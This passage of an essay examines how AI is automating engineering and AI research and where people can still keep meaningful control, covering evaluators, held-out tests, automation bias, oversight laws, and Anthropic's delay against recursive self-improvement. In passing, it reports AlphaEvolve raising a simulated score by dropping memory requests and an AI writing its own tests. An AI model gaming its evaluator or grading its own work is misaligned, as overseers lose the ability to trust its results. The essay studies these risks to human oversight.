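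METR's estimate concerns the finished models, so it doesn't show which steps AI took over. AI could double the pace by writing code and running experiments while people still come up with all the ideas. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues that there is little reason to expect the acceleration to stop, since METR observed no bottleneck. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) That conclusion is harder to assess than the estimate, because Anthropic also removed the analysis of bottlenecks.

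A second METR study, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), tested judgement directly by evaluating public models on work relevant to AI research. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two of the tasks. In one, the models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff did not consider any of them useful. In the other, the models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Progress on checkable tasks, however, continued along an exponential path.

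The checking explanation predicts this pattern, which here appears within a single field and with the same models. The pattern may not last long, because models are also improving at hard-to-check work. METR rated models as "clearly below the bar" at designing evaluations a year earlier, and rates newer ones such as Opus 5.5 as "borderline above the bar".

### Steps that go together

Companies automate sequences of steps, not just single tasks. Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2025), in *The Economic Impacts of Generative AI on the Structure of Work*, use an economic model to show how this can lead AI to take over a step that people do better. If AI does several steps in a row, a person has to check only the last result, and the benefit of fewer checks can outweigh the quality lost in the middle steps.

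Suppose an engineer has to collect the loads on a bracket, choose a safety factor and write the calculation report. By hand, these steps take 60, 10 and 60 minutes. Asking an AI model to do a step and checking its answer takes 12 minutes, and the model succeeds 90, 70 and 90 per cent of the time, respectively. If an answer is wrong, the engineer asks again.

Taken one at a time, the AI-assisted steps take 12 ÷ 0.9 ≈ 13 minutes, 12 ÷ 0.7 ≈ 17 minutes and again 13 minutes. The engineer should choose the safety factor by hand, since 10 minutes is less than 17, for a total of about 37 minutes. But if the model does all three steps and the engineer checks only the report, the expected time is

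12 ÷ (0.9 × 0.7 × 0.9) ≈ 21 minutes

So the engineer hands the safety factor to the model too, despite being better at it. This result depends on how often the model gets that step right. If it succeeded only 30 per cent of the time, the chain would take about 49 minutes and the engineer would keep the step. The result also depends on the final check. If checking the whole report took 25 minutes instead of 12, the chain would take 44 minutes, and if the check missed a bad safety factor, the time saved would be worth little.

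Demirer and colleagues found three patterns in American job data that fit the model. The tasks AI does in a job tend to be next to each other in the workflow. Jobs use AI less when the tasks suited to it are scattered. And a similar task is more likely to be automated in jobs where the neighbouring tasks are too. The evidence is only suggestive, partly because the order of tasks in each job came from a language model rather than from observing workplaces.

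In engineering, novel design depends on routine work. When agents can turn an architecture into circuits and a layout, they can try an unusual architecture, measure it and revise it, as they did with Frostbite. Automating the routine stages makes new architectural ideas much easier to test. AI therefore masters routine work first because novel design depends on it, not because creativity is harder, and novel design can follow quickly.

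### The last tenth of a job

People may stay in a job long after AI has learned most of it. In May 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, said that if AI automates 90 per cent of a job, "then everyone does the 10 percent of the job". An engineer who needs a tenth of the time for each project could finish ten projects instead of one, if there are ten to do.

The economist Joshua Gans argues in *The Last Ten Per Cent* that automation's effect on jobs depends on how the remaining tasks relate to the automated ones. If the last tenth is a bottleneck that limits the quality of the whole job, automation makes it more valuable, because people can give it more attention. A lawyer who no longer reviews routine documents can spend the time on strategy. Lower prices may also bring in more customers. If demand doesn't grow, firms need fewer people, and they may also redraw jobs so that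 one specialist monitors the AI system while another meets clients.

Engineering has bottlenecks of this kind. Nine good drawings don't help if the tenth part jams the rotor, so an engineer freed from routine drawing might spend the time on clearances. But Gans is writing about pay and employment, and the fact that engineers stay busy is weak evidence about what AI can do. People might do the last tenth of the work because AI can't, because AI does it badly enough to need checking, or because customers prefer a person.

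### What seems to come late

Choosing the goal seems likely to be a task AI masters late, because it can take years to find out whether a goal was a good one. Wei's example is a new diet, which takes a sentence to propose and years to test. Similarly, a company that decides to develop a new kind of engine may learn only after a decade whether customers wanted it. A search loop can't make thousands of attempts when each one takes that long to check.

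Specifications are also hard to check, because the tests usually come from the specification itself. If it omits something, a design can pass every test and still fail in use. METR's task of designing evaluations is the closest thing to a measurement of this skill. AI's move from "clearly below" to "borderline above" the bar on that task suggests that even if AI masters the skill late, the wait may be a few years.

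Physical testing comes late for a different reason. AI can plan a test and interpret the results, and robots increasingly run the equipment, but testing how a product holds up over years of use can't be sped up as much as a simulation can. Engineers can make a product age faster with heat and heavy loads, but they then have to show that the faster test predicts the results of the slow one. The problem is greatest for new designs, because old products have already been in use for years.

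None of these steps is unique to invention. Somebody has to decide which invoices a company should pay, and under what rules, before software can pay them. Responsibility for the result is different because a better model doesn't supply it. An evaluator can score a bridge, but if the evaluator was wrong and the bridge falls, people will want to know who accepted it, and it is up to them to decide who that should be.

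## What the order means for human control

When a bridge falls because its evaluator was wrong, somebody has to answer for accepting the design. Many companies that use AI in engineering have a plan to ensure that somebody can, and it works best if novel design is the last task AI masters.

Eremenko and Srivastava (2026), in *China graduates 1.3 million engineers per year*, describe a plan in which AI agents would take over the repetitive work that fills 40 to 60 per cent of an engineer's day, such as selecting components, maintaining parts lists and setting up simulations. People would concentrate on conceptual design, trade-offs and product strategy, and a human engineer would review and sign off everything the AI generates. Both have an interest in the plan, since Eremenko runs P-1 AI and Srivastava is chief digital officer at its customer Daikin Applied Americas.

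The plan is reassuring because the engineer who signs the design also came up with the concept. Someone who chose to cool a motor with an evaporating liquid instead of a fan knows why, and will notice if a detail from the AI defeats the purpose. If an agent proposes the concept as well as the details, the engineer has to work out the reasons from the finished design or sign without knowing them. The signature then no longer shows that the engineer understood the design from the start. A company can still follow other parts of the plan, such as testing the agent against its engineers, starting with a small project and keeping its files on its own network.

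### Tracking and tracing

The phrase "meaningful human control" began in the debate about autonomous weapons. Many governments and campaigners agreed that people must keep such control, but nobody had a detailed account of what it was. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) proposed two necessary conditions for it, which they meant to apply to civilian machines too.

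They call one condition tracking. The system has to respond to the relevant human reasons and facts, which can be checked by asking what it would do if those were different. Their example is a program that learned to tell photographs of wolves from those of huskies. It did well, but most of the wolf pictures had snow in the background, and the program had learned to track the snow. It would have classified a husky in the snow as a wolf.

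For example, suppose an engineer specifies a load of 1,000 newtons for a bracket, and a topology optimisation program finds the stiffest shape. If the engineer learns that people will also hang bags on the bracket and raises the load, the new design will reflect that, so it tracks the engineer's concern about load. But if the program has no term for vibration, the engineer's worry about vibration will not affect the shape.

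The other condition, tracing, requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to understand what it can do and what effects it may have. The same person must also understand that others may rightly hold them responsible for those effects. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe programmers who know a weapon's limits but assume that the commanders will take responsibility, and commanders who accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon. Although everyone has acted in good faith, no one is in a position to prevent the accident. The same could happen in engineering if a software company knows where its design tool fails and a customer's engineer signs the drawings without knowing.

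Tracing can link responsibility to an earlier decision. A drunk driver may be in no state to make decisions when the crash happens, but is still responsible for having chosen to drink. Similarly, an engineer can be responsible for a design a program produced overnight if they knowingly set up the program and accepted the result.

So having a person approve each step is neither necessary nor sufficient for control. Someone who presses a button whenever a light comes on is "in the loop" without controlling anything. Meeting the conditions also does not guarantee good results, because a system can respond faithfully to the reasons of someone with bad aims.

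### Where people can still hold control

People can control the process between a need and a finished product at six points: the goal, the specification, the evaluator, the held-out tests, the decision to build and certification. The cases give quite different evidence about how strong each control is.

People set the goal in every case from the antennas to Frostbite. How much control that gives them depends on what the goal leaves open. Architect Labs chose 25 programs that its processor should run well, and the agents chose the model of computing. *What the Architect Owns* (2026), a chapter of *Architecture 2.0*, a Harvard book on designing chips with AI, gives the example of a request for a virtual or augmented reality headset processor that draws under 3 watts. The request leaves open exactly which programs the headset will run, and whether 3 watts is an average or a limit the chip must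 hold when it is hot. These choices are part of the design, and the agent will make any that people don't.

The specification gives people strong control over what they write down but none over what they leave out. Verkor's agent sometimes produced a much slower processor when one line was missing from its 219-word specification. Much important knowledge is never written down. Architecture 2.0 gives the example of a packaging engineer who knows that a particular division of a chip will break its power supply without an obvious sign. A good human designer would ask that engineer, but an agent works from what it has, so somebody must first collect such knowledge and turn it into rules the agent can use.

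Human reasons affect the design most through the evaluator. When NASA changed the orbit of its three satellites, the antenna team changed mainly the fitness function, and the program produced a different antenna. This is an almost pure case of tracking. Mistakes in the evaluator have just as much effect, as when AlphaEvolve found that it could raise a simulated processor's score by dropping memory requests. Control through the evaluator also depends on who writes it, and the AI system that designed the Redwood chip wrote its own tests.

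Held-out tests have done well for their cost. Frostbite's lead was smaller on the programs its agents had not tuned it for, and nobody had to understand the processor to find that out. But a held-out test wears out if people keep using it. Suppose each of 20 useless designs has a 5 per cent chance of passing by luck. The chance that at least one passes is

1 − 0.95^20 ≈ 64 per cent

A team that sends the agent back to work after every failure and reruns the same hidden test will probably end up with a pass that means nothing. The people who hold the test have to limit attempts or keep writing new tests.

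The decision to build a physical product is a strong point of control, largely because building is expensive. A company about to spend tens of millions of dollars to make a chip has good reason to check the design first. Architecture 2.0 recommends raising the standard of evidence in steps, so that a rough simulation is enough to put a design on a list of ideas but not to send it to the factory. Software has no such natural pause, since a company can put a new scheduling rule into its data centres without manufacturing anything.

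People also have to be able to say no early enough. The same chapter describes programs meant to predict which chemotherapy would help a cancer patient. Two outside statisticians tried to reproduce the analysis and found mislabelled data and worthless predictions. Researchers had enrolled 117 patients in trials by the time anyone listened to the statisticians.

In certification, someone independent of the designer runs tests that the designer can't change. That should make it the strongest of the six, but there is little evidence from AI-designed products. The closest example is NASA's antenna, which needed the agency's approval before it flew. The processors have not yet been fabricated, and LEAP 71's rocket engines have only run on test stands.

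### Designs that nobody can explain

The main worry is that engineers will approve designs they don't understand. The Princeton group's radio chips are already an example, because engineers have no established method for finding out why a layout of that kind misses its target.

The usual reply is that engineers have always built things before they understood them. Thomas Newcomen's steam engine was pumping water out of a mine in 1712, but Sadi Carnot's theory of how much work an engine can get from heat came out in 1824. For more than a century, people relied on trial and error and generous safety margins. This is true, but less reassuring than it sounds. Boilers kept exploding long after Carnot, and strict rules on how to build and inspect them came only after disasters such as the one that killed 58 people at a Massachusetts shoe factory in 1905.

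Testing also has a limit that has nothing to do with AI. If a design fails with probability p on each trial, the chance that it survives n independent trials is (1 − p)^n. To be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below p, a tester needs enough trials without a failure to push that number under 0.05, which works out at about

n ≈ 3 ÷ p

Showing by testing that a failure rate is below 1 in 100 takes about 300 successful trials, which is feasible for a kettle switch. Aviation regulators want catastrophic failures of an airliner's systems to be rarer than about one in a billion flight hours. Showing that by testing alone would take 3 billion hours without a catastrophe, or more than 340,000 years for a single aircraft. Engineers instead use their understanding of the parts. They test each part separately, argue that the parts fail independently, and multiply the probabilities. They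 can't make that argument for a design that nobody can divide into parts.

Understanding a design also helps engineers choose which tests to run. A digital engineer who knew only the wiring diagram of Thompson's tone-detecting circuit would have had no reason to test it at a different temperature. But engineers can be wrong about a design they think they understand. The designers of the Tacoma Narrows Bridge allowed for the steady push of the wind, but in November 1940, four months after it opened, a wind of about 40 miles an hour set the deck twisting until it broke.

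The tracing condition requires someone who understands the system's capabilities and effects, but not every detail of how it works. An engineer who has measured a strange amplifier at every frequency, temperature and supply voltage it will meet in a phone could satisfy it. The same engineer could not satisfy it for a strange flight-control computer, because the computer might meet too many situations to measure and a failure would kill people. So the reply is good for products with a narrow range of use and tolerable failures, and gets weaker as the range widens or the failures become more serious.

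AI may also reduce the problem by explaining strange designs, as Claude Opus 5.5 began to do with the Princeton group's layouts.

### Whether the reviewer still reviews

A signature is a check only if the person signing would sometimes refuse. Psychologists call the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output automation bias.

In 1999 Linda Skitka and colleagues had students watch gauges in a simplified flight simulator. Students without an automatic aid responded correctly to 97 per cent of the events that mattered. Students with an aid that usually warned them caught only 59 per cent of the events it missed. In 2023 Thomas Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. Radiologists of every level of experience rated about 80 per cent of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but when it was wrong, the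 inexperienced rated 20 per cent correctly and the most experienced 45 per cent.

Neither study involved engineers, who often have days for a review and can run their own calculations. The gap between the radiologists is the result that carries over best. Experience reduced the effect but didn't come close to removing it.

Better AI could further weaken human control while making products safer. In an invented example, an AI system designs 10,000 brackets and 2 per cent are faulty. Reviewers who catch 45 per cent of the faults stop 90 faulty brackets and let 110 through. If a better model gets only 0.1 per cent wrong, and reviewers who now rarely see a fault catch one in ten, they stop one faulty bracket and let nine through, about a twelfth as many as before. A falling accident rate is therefore no evidence that people are still in control.

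Companies can measure how well their reviewers catch errors. Airport security services insert pictures of fake weapons into X-ray images to see whether screeners notice, and an engineering firm could add faulty drawings to its review queue in the same way. A reviewer who misses most of them is not working as a control, even if the firm's procedures count the review as one.

People may also lose the ability to check AI's work. In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues reported on experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find polyps during colonoscopies. In colonoscopies done without AI, the doctors found a precancerous growth 28.4 per cent of the time before the centres adopted it and 22.4 per cent afterwards. The study compared two periods instead of randomly assigning doctors, so a change in patients or workload could explain some of the drop.

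The effect on beginners may matter more. Young engineers learn what a sensible wall thickness looks like by working out a lot of wall thicknesses. If agents do that work, nobody acquires the judgement the plan leaves to people. In early 2026, Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin published a randomised experiment in which 52 mostly junior programmers learned an unfamiliar software library, with or without an AI assistant. The group with AI averaged 50 per cent on a test afterwards, compared with 67 per cent for the group without it. Among those with AI, participants who asked it to explain things did better than those who had it write the code.

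One short session with a software library is very different from ten years in a turbine company. Still, this is a problem for Eremenko and Srivastava's plan even if AI never invents anything, because the plan gives AI the work that trains the people who are supposed to do the inventing. Companies could keep some routine work as practice, much as airline pilots practise emergencies in simulators. That would use up part of the time the AI saves, and a company under pressure may not want to give up that time.

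### Rules that require a person

Several laws already insist on a human being. They were mostly not written with AI designers in mind, and they attach to different things.

In the United States, state laws generally require a licensed professional engineer to seal the plans for buildings, bridges and other public works. The engineer must have been in "responsible charge" of the work, so they can't seal a stranger's finished drawings. This requirement comes closest to the tracing condition, because it ties the result to a named person who is supposed to understand it. But many states exempt engineers who design products for the manufacturer that employs them, so a radio chip or a kettle can go on sale without a seal.

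Aircraft rules mostly apply to the aircraft itself. An airliner's structure must hold one and a half times the greatest load expected in service for at least three seconds without failing, whether a person or a program designed it. The behaviour of AI that does a job in flight is harder to test this way. In November 2025 the European Union Aviation Safety Agency proposed its first detailed requirements for trustworthy AI in aviation, covering systems that assist people or work in a team with them. A wing bracket designed by a search loop raises fewer new questions than an AI co-pilot, because the bracket only has to carry a load.

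Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, the best-known rule on human oversight, applies to AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk. The European Commission's text of *Article 14* requires makers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it safely. They must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias. This is a modest requirement, and nothing in the radiologists' results suggests that awareness of the bias would have been enough.

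It is doubtful that Article 14 covers AI that designs things. According to Jones Day's *Draft EU Guidelines Clarify When AI Systems Are High-Risk* (2026), AI connected with a regulated product, such as a lift or a machine, counts as high-risk only if it is a safety component of the product or is itself such a product. A program that designed a lift's bracket but doesn't run in the lift would seem to be neither. The European Commission's page on the draft guidelines describes a second route to high-risk status, which doesn't depend on product safety law and covers a list of sensitive uses, including hiring and education. The draft also treats a general-purpose AI system, meaning one designed for a wide range of uses, as high-risk if high-risk uses are reasonably foreseeable and the provider hasn't clearly excluded them.

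The oversight rules are also not yet in force. They were due in August 2026, but an amendment that year postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 14*). The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research briefing updated in October 2026, explains that the technical standards were late. The Commission requested them in May 2023, and the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one, on quality management. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, considers the Act's demands on high-risk systems excessive and the changes "more cosmetic than real", and argues that the EU mainly gained time.

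Patent law also requires a person, as the inventor. The computer scientist Stephen Thaler applied for American patents on a drinks container and a warning light, and named an AI system called DABUS as the inventor. In *Thaler v. Vidal* (2022), a federal appeals court ruled that only a human can be an inventor under American law. In November 2025 the US patent office replaced its guidance on inventions made with AI. The new guidance treats AI systems as tools, like laboratory equipment, and keeps the old test of whether a human conceived the invention, meaning that the person had a definite idea of the complete, working thing in mind.

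That question is hard to answer when a search program produces the design. An engineer who writes the fitness function for an antenna knows what the antenna should do, but nobody has its shape in mind until the program produces it. A company that wants a patent therefore has a reason to leave the concept to a person, or at least to describe the work as if it had. The rule may preserve human invention at some companies and may only lead others to misreport who did the work. Either way, it determines who can own a design but gives nobody the power to stop a dangerous one.

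### A video and a 14-day wait

Two groups of people who work with the strongest AI models have recently added checks of their own.

The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), a leading conference in theoretical computer science, faces an extreme version of the problem of designs that nobody understands. STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* warns that AI tools let people write papers that solve important open problems without understanding the problem or why anyone cares about it. A computer may be able to confirm that such a proof is correct, but that wouldn't enable the author to answer questions about it after the talk.

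Every paper submitted to the 2027 conference therefore needs a video. STOC's *Author Video Instructions* ask for 20 to 30 minutes in which a visible human author explains the main results, the ideas behind the proofs and the difficulties. Authors may use AI to prepare the slides but not to give the talk. A paper without a video counts as withdrawn, and reviewers may reject a paper for a poor talk alone. Under STOC's *Call for Papers*, all authors must be human and are responsible for what they submit. Nobody may be an author of more than five papers.

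This is close to a direct test of tracing, since someone has to show that they understand the work. Watching the videos also takes fairly little time. STOC's public list of submissions has 1,665 papers. At 25 minutes each, the videos last about 694 hours, or seven hours for each of the committee's 99 members if they split them evenly.

The policies also have clear weaknesses. Reviewers don't have to watch the recordings and can't interrupt them with questions, so an author could memorize a good script. The committee calls the policies experiments. With little extra effort, an engineering company could go further by having the engineer who signs a design explain it to colleagues, who can ask questions such as what happens if the coolant leaks.

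Anthropic's check relies on a delay rather than on understanding. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), by the company's chief executive, argues that AI development should slow down enough for people to steer it, but rejects a complete stop. As an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on improving AI capabilities. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that the delay could grow over time. Amodei also wants a law that would start with a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days and let a government agency lengthen it.

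The wait before a new model starts work on its successor is meant to prevent what Amodei calls full recursive self-improvement, in which each model builds the next and no person intervenes or understands what is happening. A chip company has to wait for its factory between designs, but an AI developer can use a new model to work on the next one immediately. The wait creates a pause like the one manufacturing already gives other engineers.

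How much the 14-day wait slows AI progress is in dispute. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, supposes that six more generations of models will pass before people lose the ability to stop the process. The waits would then total 84 days, and Häggström, who thinks Anthropic should stop altogether, finds the offer hopelessly inadequate. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, used a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project to estimate the effect of keeping such a wait throughout the period of fastest progress. The medians are below, and Lifland stresses that the uncertainty is wide.

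| Length of wait | Delay until AI fully automates AI research | Delay until AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

Under that assumption, Häggström's 84 days is an upper limit, because it leaves out any progress researchers could make with the previous model during the waits. Lifland welcomes the experiment partly as practice and wants longer periods. The AI Futures Project thinks making the risks very small would take many years of slowdown and probably an agreement with China.

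A two-week delay also works as a check only if people test the model during that time and are free to reject it. The company set the rule itself and can drop it, which is one reason Amodei also proposes giving outside evaluators roughly the same access as employees and giving the government power to block dangerous models.

### Control in name only, or control over goals and tests

In the pessimistic case, AI produces designs faster than people can read them, and most are good, so reviewers get used to agreeing. Young engineers never learn enough to disagree, and the older ones retire. AI also writes the tests, because writing them is slow. Each person assumes that somebody else has checked the work properly, which is the responsibility gap that Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven described. People still sign every drawing, but human reasons no longer affect what is in it.

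All of this could happen with AI that is reliable and not hostile. Each step is a sensible way to save time, and there is some evidence for most of them, though it comes more often from radiologists, students and programmers than from engineers.

In the optimistic case, people gain control by giving up the details. Architecture 2.0 argues that the architect should own the whole design loop: what problem it solves, what evidence counts, who can reject a result and who commits to building it. Engineers have always done these things, but often by instinct. An experienced designer may distrust a simulation without writing down why. An agent can't work from that instinct, so somebody has to write it down, where colleagues, customers and regulators can read it and object. The chapter proposes a test: when a design goes wrong, the records should show which people defined the goal, trusted the evidence,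 had the authority to refuse and accepted the risk. If the records name no one, the company has hidden its decisions instead of automating them.

The cases give this some support. An engineer can read an antenna's fitness function in minutes, and changing the function changed the antenna. Reading 10^30 possible wire shapes would not have given anyone control. A few decisions with more effect are also easier to review carefully, which matters if tired reviewers are the main danger. An engineer has time to think about each test when writing ten a week, but not about each drawing when signing 200.

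But concentrating control also makes mistakes more damaging. Leaving vibration out of the evaluator can spoil every part the loop produces, whereas getting one wall thickness wrong spoils only that part. Writing good goals and tests also takes experience that engineers used to gain from routine work.

I think the optimistic case comes about when a company sets out to achieve it, and the pessimistic case is what happens when nobody does. The practical differences are small and easy to look for. In the optimistic case, someone other than the design agent's own developers writes the final tests, and the person who signs has to explain the design to people who can ask questions. Reviewers catch most of the deliberately planted faults, and someone has the power to refuse the design before the money is spent.

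The choice may become less clear over time. METR has found that AI models are getting better at designing evaluations. If that continues, AI will soon be able to write the tests as well, and its tests may be better than people's. A company could let AI write them and still keep control, provided that a person can say what each test is for and would notice if it tested for the wrong thing.
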